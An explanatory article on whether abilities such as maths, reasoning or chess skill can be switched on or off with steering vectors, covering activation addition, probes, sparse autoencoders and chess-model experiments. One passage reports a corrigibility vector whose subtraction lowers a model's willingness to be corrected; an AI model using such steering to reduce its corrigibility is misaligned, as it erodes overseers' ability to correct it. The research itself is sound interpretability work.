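# Whether high-level capabilities can be isolated as steering vectors in neural networks

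## Directions, steering vectors and what the question asks

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a neural network's internal state while the network is running, to change its output without changing its trained parameters. Researchers have used steering vectors to make language models' replies more flattering or more cautious, to turn plain prose into Shakespearean English, and to swap one programming language for another. They disagree about whether adding a vector could also raise or lower a model's mathematical ability or overall intelligence, or whether such broad abilities are spread across so many parts of the network that changing them would mean replacing the model.

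Steering can trivially reduce a model's intelligence, because a large enough push ruins the text altogether. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that large multiples of their vectors made answers worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, so they kept the multiples small. The claims worth debating are that a vector could raise an ability, or lower one without harming the others.

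### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the result into a probability for every token that could come next. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the machine as a chain of functions, which amounts to

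R(Bₙ(… B₃(B₂(E(X))) …))

where X is the text, E looks up the vectors, each B is a layer and R is the readout. To write a sentence, the program draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the chain again.

Each layer has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector at each token position instead of overwriting it. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. In the models that researchers usually steer, it is a few thousand numbers long.

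A network's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, of which even a small language model has billions, while steering changes the activations using a vector of a few thousand numbers. This difference in size is a good reason to doubt that a vector could contain a skill, but not that it could trigger a skill already in the weights.

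### Adding a direction and taking one out

Call the activation at some layer and position h. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength and sign. Panickssery and colleagues add v at one layer, to every position after the user's prompt; Beaglehole and colleagues add one vector per layer, at all positions.

The vector v is usually a difference of means. In an early version, *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Panickssery and colleagues use hundreds of contrasting pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question printed twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the residual stream at the answer letter in each copy, subtract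 one from the other, and average the differences over all pairs.

Here is the recipe with activations of three numbers, for a made-up model that can answer flatteringly or frankly.

| | Flattering | Frank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 5, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 5, −1) |
| Question 2 | (6, 5, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 3, 1) |
| Mean | (5, 5, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |

So v = (3, 4, 0). The third number is 0 because the differences within the pairs were opposite and cancelled when averaged. Suppose a new input produces h = (1, 2, 7). Steering with α = 1 gives (4, 6, 7), and α = −1 gives (−2, −2, 7).

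Directional ablation takes a direction out instead. A direction is a line through activation space, given by a vector of length one. The length of (3, 4, 0) is 5, so the direction here is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The rule is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where h·u, the dot product, multiplies matching entries and adds them up; it measures how much of u the activation contains. For h = (1, 2, 7) that is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times u leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 7), and the dot product of this with u is zero. Researchers were erasing distinctions from a model's activations to see what changed before steering vectors became popular: *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) built on one such method.

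Steering adds the same vector to every activation, while ablation removes each activation's whole component along u. For a second activation, (6, 8, 1), steering with α = 1 again adds (3, 4, 0), giving (9, 12, 1), and ablation subtracts 10u, leaving (0, 0, 1). Steering at a fixed layer therefore amounts to changing the layer's bias, a constant it adds whatever the input. Both operations leave the third number unchanged at the layer where the edit happens, but every later layer computes with the edited vector, and the formulas don't guarantee that the effects stay narrow.

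In practice, steering results are uneven. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to be corrected and changed by the operators. Over 50 test questions, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Their sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test, where the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Braun (2025) stresses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering can fail on individual inputs even when it shifts the average.

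### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should adding a vector do anything sensible at all? The standard answer is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people had meant three things by this:

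- The differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one direction.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, can read off the value of the concept.
- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were.

They then connect the three, as the last step of a transformer shows. The model computes a final vector c from the context and stores a vector w(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(c·w(y)), so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are c·(w(queen) − w(king)). Adding αv to c changes these log odds by αv·(w(queen) − w(king)), which is linear in α. If v is also at right angles to w(King) − w(king), adding αv shifts the odds between "queen" and "king" without changing the odds between "King" and "king".

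Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". At α = 0.2 it was "queen", and at α = 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. They also collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb tenses, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the pairs lined up with a common direction far better than random word pairs did.

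This elegant result is about choosing between words, and it may have little to do with abilities. The mathematics covers only the last layer, where only the readout is left to compute, and it needs pairs of outputs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". It is hard to say what the equivalent pair would be for skill at algebra, which is exercised over many layers and many tokens.

There is plenty of other evidence for linear representations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work that found them for places, dates and whether a statement is true. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of how hidden concepts give rise to text, that learning to predict the next token produces linear structure whatever the architecture. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,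 2026) observes that such proofs concern the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

Lee and colleagues also object, fairly, that the hypothesis often goes untested. A feature here is a direction or unit that responds to a recognisable property of the input or of the model's own processing. Known counterexamples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, but no counterexample could refute the weak form, that some are. They ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim, and to state whether later computation uses the feature or a probe can merely read it.

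Whether linear probes find a feature can depend on how researchers define it. When researchers probed a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello, accuracy was only 62 to 75% for black and white discs but reached 99% for "my" and "your" discs. The model had a linear representation of the board, but the first probes used the wrong categories to find it. Linear tools can also find nothing for knowledge that a model does have. In the models they examined, researchers found a linear map from a country to its capital but none from a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well.

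### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known exception to the one-direction picture in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need more than one dimension, meaning that no rotation or shift splits them into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year, each arranged in order on a circle.

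Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use the circle of weekdays. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did.

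Steering is awkward when the days of the week are arranged in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps, moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding the vector (−0.38, 0.78), while moving from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87). "One day later" is a rotation, so no single vector performs it for every day. If such a small operation has no steering vector of its own, we should not expect a whole repertoire of operations to have one, unless the vector works by activating machinery that carries them out.

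The circle lies in a flat plane, so it is still linear in a looser sense. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites a similar clarification by the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who define linearity by whether features add and scale and allow a feature to have several dimensions. On that reading, Engels and colleagues refute only the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis.

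More recently, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cast doubt on whether the points between days on the circle are meaningful. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same drift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused drifts of similar size. Activations from tens of thousands of snippets of web text ending in a weekday fell into seven clusters, with nothing in between.

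We can always vary the steering coefficient α smoothly, but the model may have only a few distinct states, and values of α between them may not correspond to any intermediate level of an ability. Increasing α therefore may not turn the ability up gradually.

### Sparse autoencoders

To use difference of means, a researcher must already know which contrast to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without a contrast chosen in advance. SAEs were developed because of superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into its activations than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model both stores and reads them linearly. Under superposition, the individual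 entries of an activation mean little because each belongs to many features at once.

An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ D · ReLU(E · h)

The matrix E has one row per feature, and multiplying it by h gives each feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. D has one column per feature, and the SAE adds up these columns, weighted by the remaining scores. Training rewards an accurate copy of h and penalises the use of many features, so most scores are zero.

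Each column of D is a vector of the same length as h, so each is a candidate steering vector. A famous example, recounted by Lee and colleagues, is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the Anthropic researchers amplified this feature, the model's replies turned to the bridge. In the same study, they found a feature for code that implements addition. This seems closer to an ability, but a feature can identify code that adds numbers without taking part in adding them.

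SAEs also have trouble with circles. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to cover a circle with many similar dictionary entries instead of two that span the plane. They found the circle of weekdays only by grouping entries that point in similar directions, so someone who examines entries one at a time could miss it.

### Capability, disposition, elicitation, separability

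Disputes about steering and ability often depend on what words mean. Four terms need fixed definitions, and the example of someone who learned French at school can illustrate all of them.

A model has a capability if it can do something successfully over a range of inputs, given a suitable prompt or setting, just as a person who speaks French can hold a conversation on most everyday subjects in suitable circumstances. Settings include things such as the length of answer the user allows. They should not include edits to the activations, because then anything a steering vector brought about would count by definition as something the model could already do.

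A disposition is what a model or a person tends to do, among the things they can do. An example is a person's tendency to reply in English when a waiter in Paris greets her.

Elicitation means getting a model to use a capability it already has, much as a waiter who knows no English gets a French speaker to use her French. Beaglehole and colleagues repeat an example in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many staff the BBC had. The reply to the direct question was that it did not have the exact number, but a roundabout question produced the information.

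Separability is the degree to which one capability can change while the others stay as they were. Could she lose her French and keep her Italian? (Braun uses the same word for how far apart two sets of activations lie, which is a different thing.)

Most of the successes of steering concern dispositions. To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues gave their steered models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem-solving, and found no significant effect on the scores. This was the result they wanted, since they aimed to change how the model behaves and keep what it knows. It is less encouraging for the question about intelligence, because a vector that shifts the model's answers about its own correction by 26 percentage points had no detectable effect on its ability as measured by MMLU.

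### Four questions in one

The question "Can a vector carry intelligence?" combines at least four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

To find out whether a model represents an ability, researchers look for a direction, or some other pattern in the activations, that tracks it. Finding such a pattern doesn't show that the model can use it well. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, as Mistral does, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday sums right.

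To test whether a vector can switch an ability on, one adds v and counts correct answers. If the count goes up, the computation that solves each problem must come from the weights, because v is the same for every problem and so holds no information about any particular one. The natural first explanation is therefore elicitation, meaning that v draws out an ability the model already had. This is not proof, because a constant vector might conceivably supply the one piece missing from an otherwise complete mechanism.

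To find out whether an ability can be removed alone, researchers must ablate it and then test everything else the model can do. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable in this sense, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word cannot be put into both languages at once. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether mathematics and general reasoning are separable, and the answer may differ from one network to another.

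Steering leaves the file of weights unchanged, which suggests that the steered system is still the same model. But if the vector took the model from poor to good at mathematics, many people would want to call it a different one. Measuring how much the system had changed would not settle the question, because people would still have to decide how much change makes a different model.

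## Representing skill and having skill

A language model trained on other people's chess games could represent skill for reasons unrelated to how well it can play. If a researcher records the model's activations on thousands of games and finds a direction that separates games between strong players from games between weak ones, that direction may therefore not be the model's own chess ability.

### Topic, author and machinery

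A "skill direction" could be any of three things, and each has its own test.

- **The topic.** The direction is active when the text is about chess, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active when the text is about the bridge. To test for this, give the model a newspaper profile of a grandmaster that contains no moves. A topic direction will respond to it, and steering with that direction will make the model talk about chess.
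- **An estimate of the author.** The direction tracks how good the players in this particular game seem to be. To test for this, keep the problem the same and change the evidence about who is playing. Two games can reach the same position, one by sensible moves and the other by a string of mistakes. The best next move is the same in both, so a direction that differs sharply between them tracks the players.
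- **The machinery.** The direction is part of the computation that finds good moves. To test for this, ablate it and then give the model every encouragement to play well, such as the record of a game between masters. If good play returns, the machinery is somewhere else.

The test for machinery resembles a criterion that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) takes from the philosophical literature. By this criterion, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to solve sums it could solve before.

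Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for estimating the author's skill. Weak chess players often leave a queen where the opponent can take it, so a model that always predicted the best move would predict their games badly. The same is true of text on the internet, which contains plenty of wrong algebra. A model may therefore have a capability that it seldom displays, because the text so far looks like the work of someone who lacks it. A vector that raised the model's estimate of the author's skill would then improve the model's score without adding any ability.

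### A chess model that underplays

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides the cleanest example. Karvonen trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The models were trained only to predict the next character in the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on), without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

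The models learned to play chess anyway. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. That setting plays at about 1300 on the Elo scale, where higher ratings mean stronger players. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not reciting games from memory.

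Karvonen then trained linear probes on the activations. In the larger model, a probe could read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% in an untrained network. The first probe for White's rating had an average error of 150 points. This was a modest result, because most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900 and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. Karvonen therefore switched to the cleaner task of distinguishing players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe got 90.5% right on the larger model and 69.3% on its untrained counterpart.

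The rating was easiest to read from the final layer, while the board was easy to read by layer 12 of 16. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the position and some candidate moves in parallel as it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move at the end.

Karvonen made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations over 2,000 low-skill games from the average over 2,000 high-skill games, using turns 25 to 35. Each model then played 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a limit on how far it could search. Games began normally in half of the conditions and after 20 random moves in the others.

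| Model and start | Score without steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6 after a random opening, but it added only 2.7 percentage points in normal games. The most natural explanation is that the model imitates the players it sees. Twenty random moves look like the work of two terrible players, so a model trained to continue games as those players would keeps playing badly. To check this, Karvonen ran the rating probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Adding the vector raises the model's estimate of the players' skill, and the model recovers much of its playing strength.

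In normal games, the model was probably already playing about as well as it could, since the average rating in its training data was 1690, which Karvonen puts above the model's own strength. There was therefore little skill for the vector to restore. If the vector had added new chess ability, it would probably have helped in normal games too, so the pattern fits elicitation of existing skill much better.

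Even with the vector, the larger model scored 43.2% after random openings, far below its 69.6% in normal games. The vector may have corrected the estimate only partly, or the model may really be worse at strange positions. Karvonen reports results from the best settings found for each condition. Choosing settings this way could explain part of the small gains in normal games, but hardly the jump from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings.

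The results with the vector subtracted are harder to interpret. A fall from 69.6% to 11.9% could mean that the model was imitating beginners or that the subtraction had damaged it. Karvonen used only steering strengths that left more than 98% of moves legal, which rules out gross damage. Ruling out subtler damage would require comparing the steered model's mistakes with those of real beginners.

### Maia-2: the same board at eleven ratings

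Karvonen's models had to infer the players' ratings from the game, whereas Maia-2, a chess transformer from the CSSLab at the University of Toronto, receives the rating as an input. It is designed to predict the move a human player of that rating would make, including mistakes. The rating input has 11 settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and researchers can change it while keeping the board and the weights the same.

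In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to study whether the network plays worse at low settings because it fails to detect threats, such as an attack on its queen, or because it detects them but doesn't act on them. They collected more than 1.1 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

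They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone, such as a knight attacking two more valuable pieces at once, and trained a linear probe for each concept at each rating. The probes averaged 96% accuracy, and the standard deviation of a typical concept's accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. If "awareness" means what a linear probe can detect, the lab's claim that the network's awareness of chess concepts stays constant is therefore nearly right. Probes trained at the highest rating got about 93% when Jiao and colleagues applied them to activations from the lowest, so there is a slight drift.

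Maia-2's architecture makes this stability less surprising. Its first stage turns the board into features without receiving the rating, which enters only afterwards, in the attention heads of two transformer blocks. Because these blocks only add to the residual stream, the first stage's features can easily remain there at every rating. The earlier paper *Maia-2* (2024) describes the representation just before the rating enters as the network's comprehensive understanding of the board.

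A probe may also find a concept that the network doesn't use to choose its move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes found information about the opponent's moves in a chess network, but that experiments replacing activations gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it.

Jiao and colleagues' retraining experiment is more informative than their probes. They froze everything except the last layer, a linear map from the final vector to the possible moves, which holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough data, they trained a fresh copy of this layer to choose the best move. At ratings below 1200, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it at the low ones. A linear map can only reweight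 what is already in the vector, so the low-rating activations must have contained most of the information needed to choose the better moves.

However, this did not produce a stronger chess player. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each new layer on positions where the best move deals with one known concept, such as a threat to the piece on a particular square. Sorting the positions this way removed much of the difficulty of chess, which lies in noticing which of several threats matters. On positions governed by other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original in every rating band from 1200 up. The concepts also describe only the current board, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning several moves ahead.

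The same team also tried steering. They trained an SAE on Maia-2's activations, picked out the features that best signalled each concept, and amplified them. Below a rating of 1200, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They chose the features separately for each concept and tuned how much to amplify them for each concept and rating, so this is a set of separate interventions rather than a single vector for playing strength. Each intervention makes the network act on one thing it had already encoded.

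Yet Maia-2's designers did build in something very like a single skill vector. The network converts the rating into a vector and adds it to the attention queries, which govern what each token takes in from the others. For a given rating, this vector is the same on every board. On Jiao and colleagues' positions, switching from the vector for ratings below 1200 to the one for 1800 to 1999 raises accuracy from 14.4% to 89.4%, although they selected the positions for showing such a rise. A constant vector can therefore switch a network between weak and strong play if the network was trained to respond to it.

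### A placebo for a direction

The Maia-2 steering experiment used random features as its control, and these are easy to outperform. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows what a stricter control can reveal.

Its subject is the absolute pin, in which a piece cannot legally move because doing so would expose its own king to an enemy bishop, rook or queen. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters by Ruoss and colleagues (2024) that imitates a strong chess program. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), their approach can reach grandmaster strength without searching through future moves.

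The first results looked good. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. Shifting the activations along the pin direction also changed the network's evaluation of the position.

The study then tested a placebo, a direction for the broader pattern of a king standing in line with a bishop, rook or queen. This alignment occurs in every pin, but also in positions without one. With pushes of the same size, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two directions were almost at right angles. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its estimate of the position did. In both this network and a smaller one with 9 million parameters, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where the push had the most effect.

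A random direction is too weak a control for testing a steering vector. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any particular direction the network uses, so outperforming it shows only that the tested direction matters somehow. A better control is a vector for a neighbouring concept, made by the same method and scaled to the same length. Experiments should also measure the behaviour the claim is about. For chess, that means the move or the result of the game, rather than only a shift in some intermediate number.

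Karvonen's experiment measures outcomes well, since it counts points against an opponent, but its controls are weaker. It compares adding the skill vector with no steering and with subtracting the same vector. A good placebo would be a vector computed from the difference between normal games and games with random openings, ignoring the players' ratings. If adding this vector restored the model's play equally well, the original might represent "an ordinary game" more than "strong players". Steering would still be eliciting ability the model already had, but "skill vector" would be the wrong name.

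### Five hundred concepts

In language models, the largest collection of steering vectors for human traits comes from Beaglehole and colleagues, who published the final version of their work in *Science* in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists with examples:

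- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- preferences for places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

To find a steering vector for the concept "conspiracy theorist", they recorded a model's activations on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. At each layer, they fitted a predictor that can learn curved boundaries between the two sets. They then computed how the predictor's output changes as each activation moves a little, and used the direction to which the output is most sensitive overall as the layer's steering vector.

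According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the method found a concept in less than a minute on one graphics processor, using fewer than 500 examples. The team used large open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and found newer and larger models easier to steer. They could not test closed models such as Claude.

None of the five classes consists of abilities. Experts and personas come closest, and the three-way distinction matters most for them. A vector for "medievalist" could make a model bring up monasteries, write as a historian would, or recall more facts about the Middle Ages. Only the last would be a gain in performance. Similarly, a convincing imitation of Ada Lovelace does not show that the model has become better at mathematics. Radhakrishnan, one of the team, told MIT News that steering can also emphasise "reasoning"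 in a model's responses, but responses can contain more reasoning without being correct more often.

Language models learn to predict text written by many kinds of people, so predicting it well requires representing what kind of person is writing. If steering towards an expert did improve a model's answers, the first explanation to consider would be that steering had changed the model's estimate of the author.

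The strongest hint that steering improves ability comes from UC San Diego, which reports that it raised performance on narrow tasks such as translating programs from Python to C++. The team's 2025 preprint shows why such scores should be interpreted carefully. There, the target language was JavaScript, but the prompt asked only for "a single, different re-writing" of a Python program and never named the language. A program that did not look like JavaScript counted as a failure, and a judge model rated the others from 1 to 5. A vector could do well on this test just by conveying which language the researchers wanted, which would change the model's disposition but not its skill at JavaScript.

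### Features for reasoning

Researchers using SAEs have made the more direct claim that single features encode a model's reasoning. They have looked for such features in two main ways. Galichin and colleagues (2025) listed words associated with reasoning and searched for features that activate selectively on them. Other groups compared text with and without step-by-step reasoning and kept the features whose activity differed most. When researchers amplified features found the second way, models reasoned at greater length and expressed more confidence, which could suggest that these features carry the reasoning.

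Feature names in general warrant caution. In Anthropic's procedure, which many others have followed, a second language model reads snippets of text on which a feature is active and writes a description, so the description covers what activates the feature rather than its effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1 with publicly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic steering effects, but these depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

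The most thorough criticism of reasoning features is by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They point out that written-out reasoning also differs from other text in its vocabulary, with many more words like "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that detects "wait" would therefore separate the two kinds of text very well without detecting reasoning itself.

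They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour the words. Suppose the activation on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that all such text shares, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, has an average squared length of one, and spreads evenly over k − 1 further directions. Now let the SAE have a feature for every one of the k directions, all at right angles, and choose the scores z that minimise

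‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here the columns of W are the directions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and λ sets the penalty for using features. The solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than λ/2.

Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that the cut-off is 0.25. The cue has a coordinate of 1 and comes out as 0.75. If g spreads over 64 directions, its typical coordinate is 1/√64 = 0.125, which is below the cut-off, so most of g vanishes. In general, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives from b·g is at most

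b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

This comes to about 5% for 64 directions and 0.3% for 144. The SAE keeps the word and discards nearly all the variation, even though its dictionary could represent both perfectly. Ma and colleagues describe this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments. Real SAEs learn their dictionaries during training.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. A few of the words that most activated each feature were added to text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

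For the remaining features, they used a language model to search for counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature no longer activated. No feature met all three of their conditions: activating on reasoning, staying inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning, and staying active when reasoning is paraphrased. In a small steering study, amplifying the features hardly changed scores on the benchmarks they tested.

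This is strong evidence that these features aren't detectors of reasoning, but weaker evidence about the mechanisms that produce it. Most of the tests concern which texts activate a feature, and a component that carries out a step of an argument might well respond to the word "therefore" too. Also, if their theory is right and an SAE discards whatever varies between one piece of reasoning and another, failing to find reasoning in its features doesn't show that the model lacks a distributed representation of it.

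A word detector could still be useful for steering. A model's output becomes part of its input, so a vector that makes it write "wait" more often could lead it to recheck a calculation and correct an error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that steering such a feature may change what the model writes afterwards. They saw little benefit from it, but they had chosen their features for their ability to distinguish texts. Vectors trained specifically to raise mathematics scores could behave quite differently.

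## Single vectors that raise reasoning scores

Constant vectors can raise a language model's scores on arithmetic and competition mathematics, sometimes by a lot. In the best-understood cases, the vector changes how the model begins its answer or how much working it writes down, while the mathematical ability comes from the model's weights. The models whose scores rose had at most 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to larger ones.

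### One arithmetic prompt

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) searched for steering vectors without specifying what the vectors should do. They added a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusted its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They reasoned that a small change with a large effect on later layers must lie along a direction the network uses. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the output.

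Mack and Turner tried this on Qwen-1.8B-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. The prompt contained one solved problem, "a=6+2, b=3+7. What is a*b?", with the answer 80 but no working, followed by a new problem with a=5+6 and b=2+7. Of the 32 vectors they trained on this single prompt, 7 made the model write out its steps. One of those 7 raised accuracy on other problems of this form from 11%, the unsteered model's score, to 63%.

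In its steered reply to the training problem, the model first repeated 80, the answer to the example. It then offered an explanation, worked out that a = 11 and b = 9, and finished with 11 × 9 = 99. Mack and Turner counted a reply as correct if it stated the correct result anywhere, so this one counted despite its wrong first answer.

The gain comes from writing out the steps. To answer immediately, the network has to do two additions and a multiplication in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down 11 and 9 first, they become part of its input, and only 11 × 9 is left to compute. Each written token also gives the network another pass through its layers, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones.

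The vector is very unlikely to have contained the arithmetic, since Mack and Turner trained it on one prompt and never rewarded a correct answer. The model could evidently already add and multiply small numbers, but an example that showed no working had led it to skip the steps too, so the 11% understates its ability. A fairer baseline would be the same model given an example that shows the steps, which might well do as well as the vector. Mack and Turner present the result similarly, as a rediscovery of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason step by step) by a method that doesn't require knowing about it.

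### Successes minus failures

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a reasoning direction more deliberately. They recorded the residual stream while a model processed problems it could solve, and contrasted it with the residual stream on either problems the model got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. Their vector was the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. They added it at the middle layer with a range of positive and negative strengths.

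Steering slightly improved two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, at completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the expected answer is "Mary". It also improved a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on bAbI, a set of simple deductions about which animal fears which, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Højer and colleagues left the Pythia models out of these harder tests because they could not do them adequately. They add that a vector made from a model's own activations cannot be expected to improve it on a task it cannot already do adequately, which implies that the method elicits ability instead of creating it.

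In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the model has to find the total. Without steering, Mistral added 2 and 1/2 and answered 2.5. With steering, it wrote that half of 2 is 1 bolt of white fibre, and answered 3. Like Qwen, the steered model wrote down one more intermediate result, which gave it the right number to add. Extra written steps can't explain the improvement on bAbI, though, because Højer and colleagues scored the model there by ranking a fixed list of possible answers, without any written working.

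A vector made from bAbI raised the GSM8K score about as much as GSM8K's own vector. Højer and colleagues think the vector captures something about how the model processes reasoning tasks in general. This is possible, but both tasks would also share a direction that separates ordinary text from random characters, and they might share one for careful writing. To tell these explanations apart, one could make a placebo vector from recipes and random characters, scale it to the same length and see whether it also raises the score.

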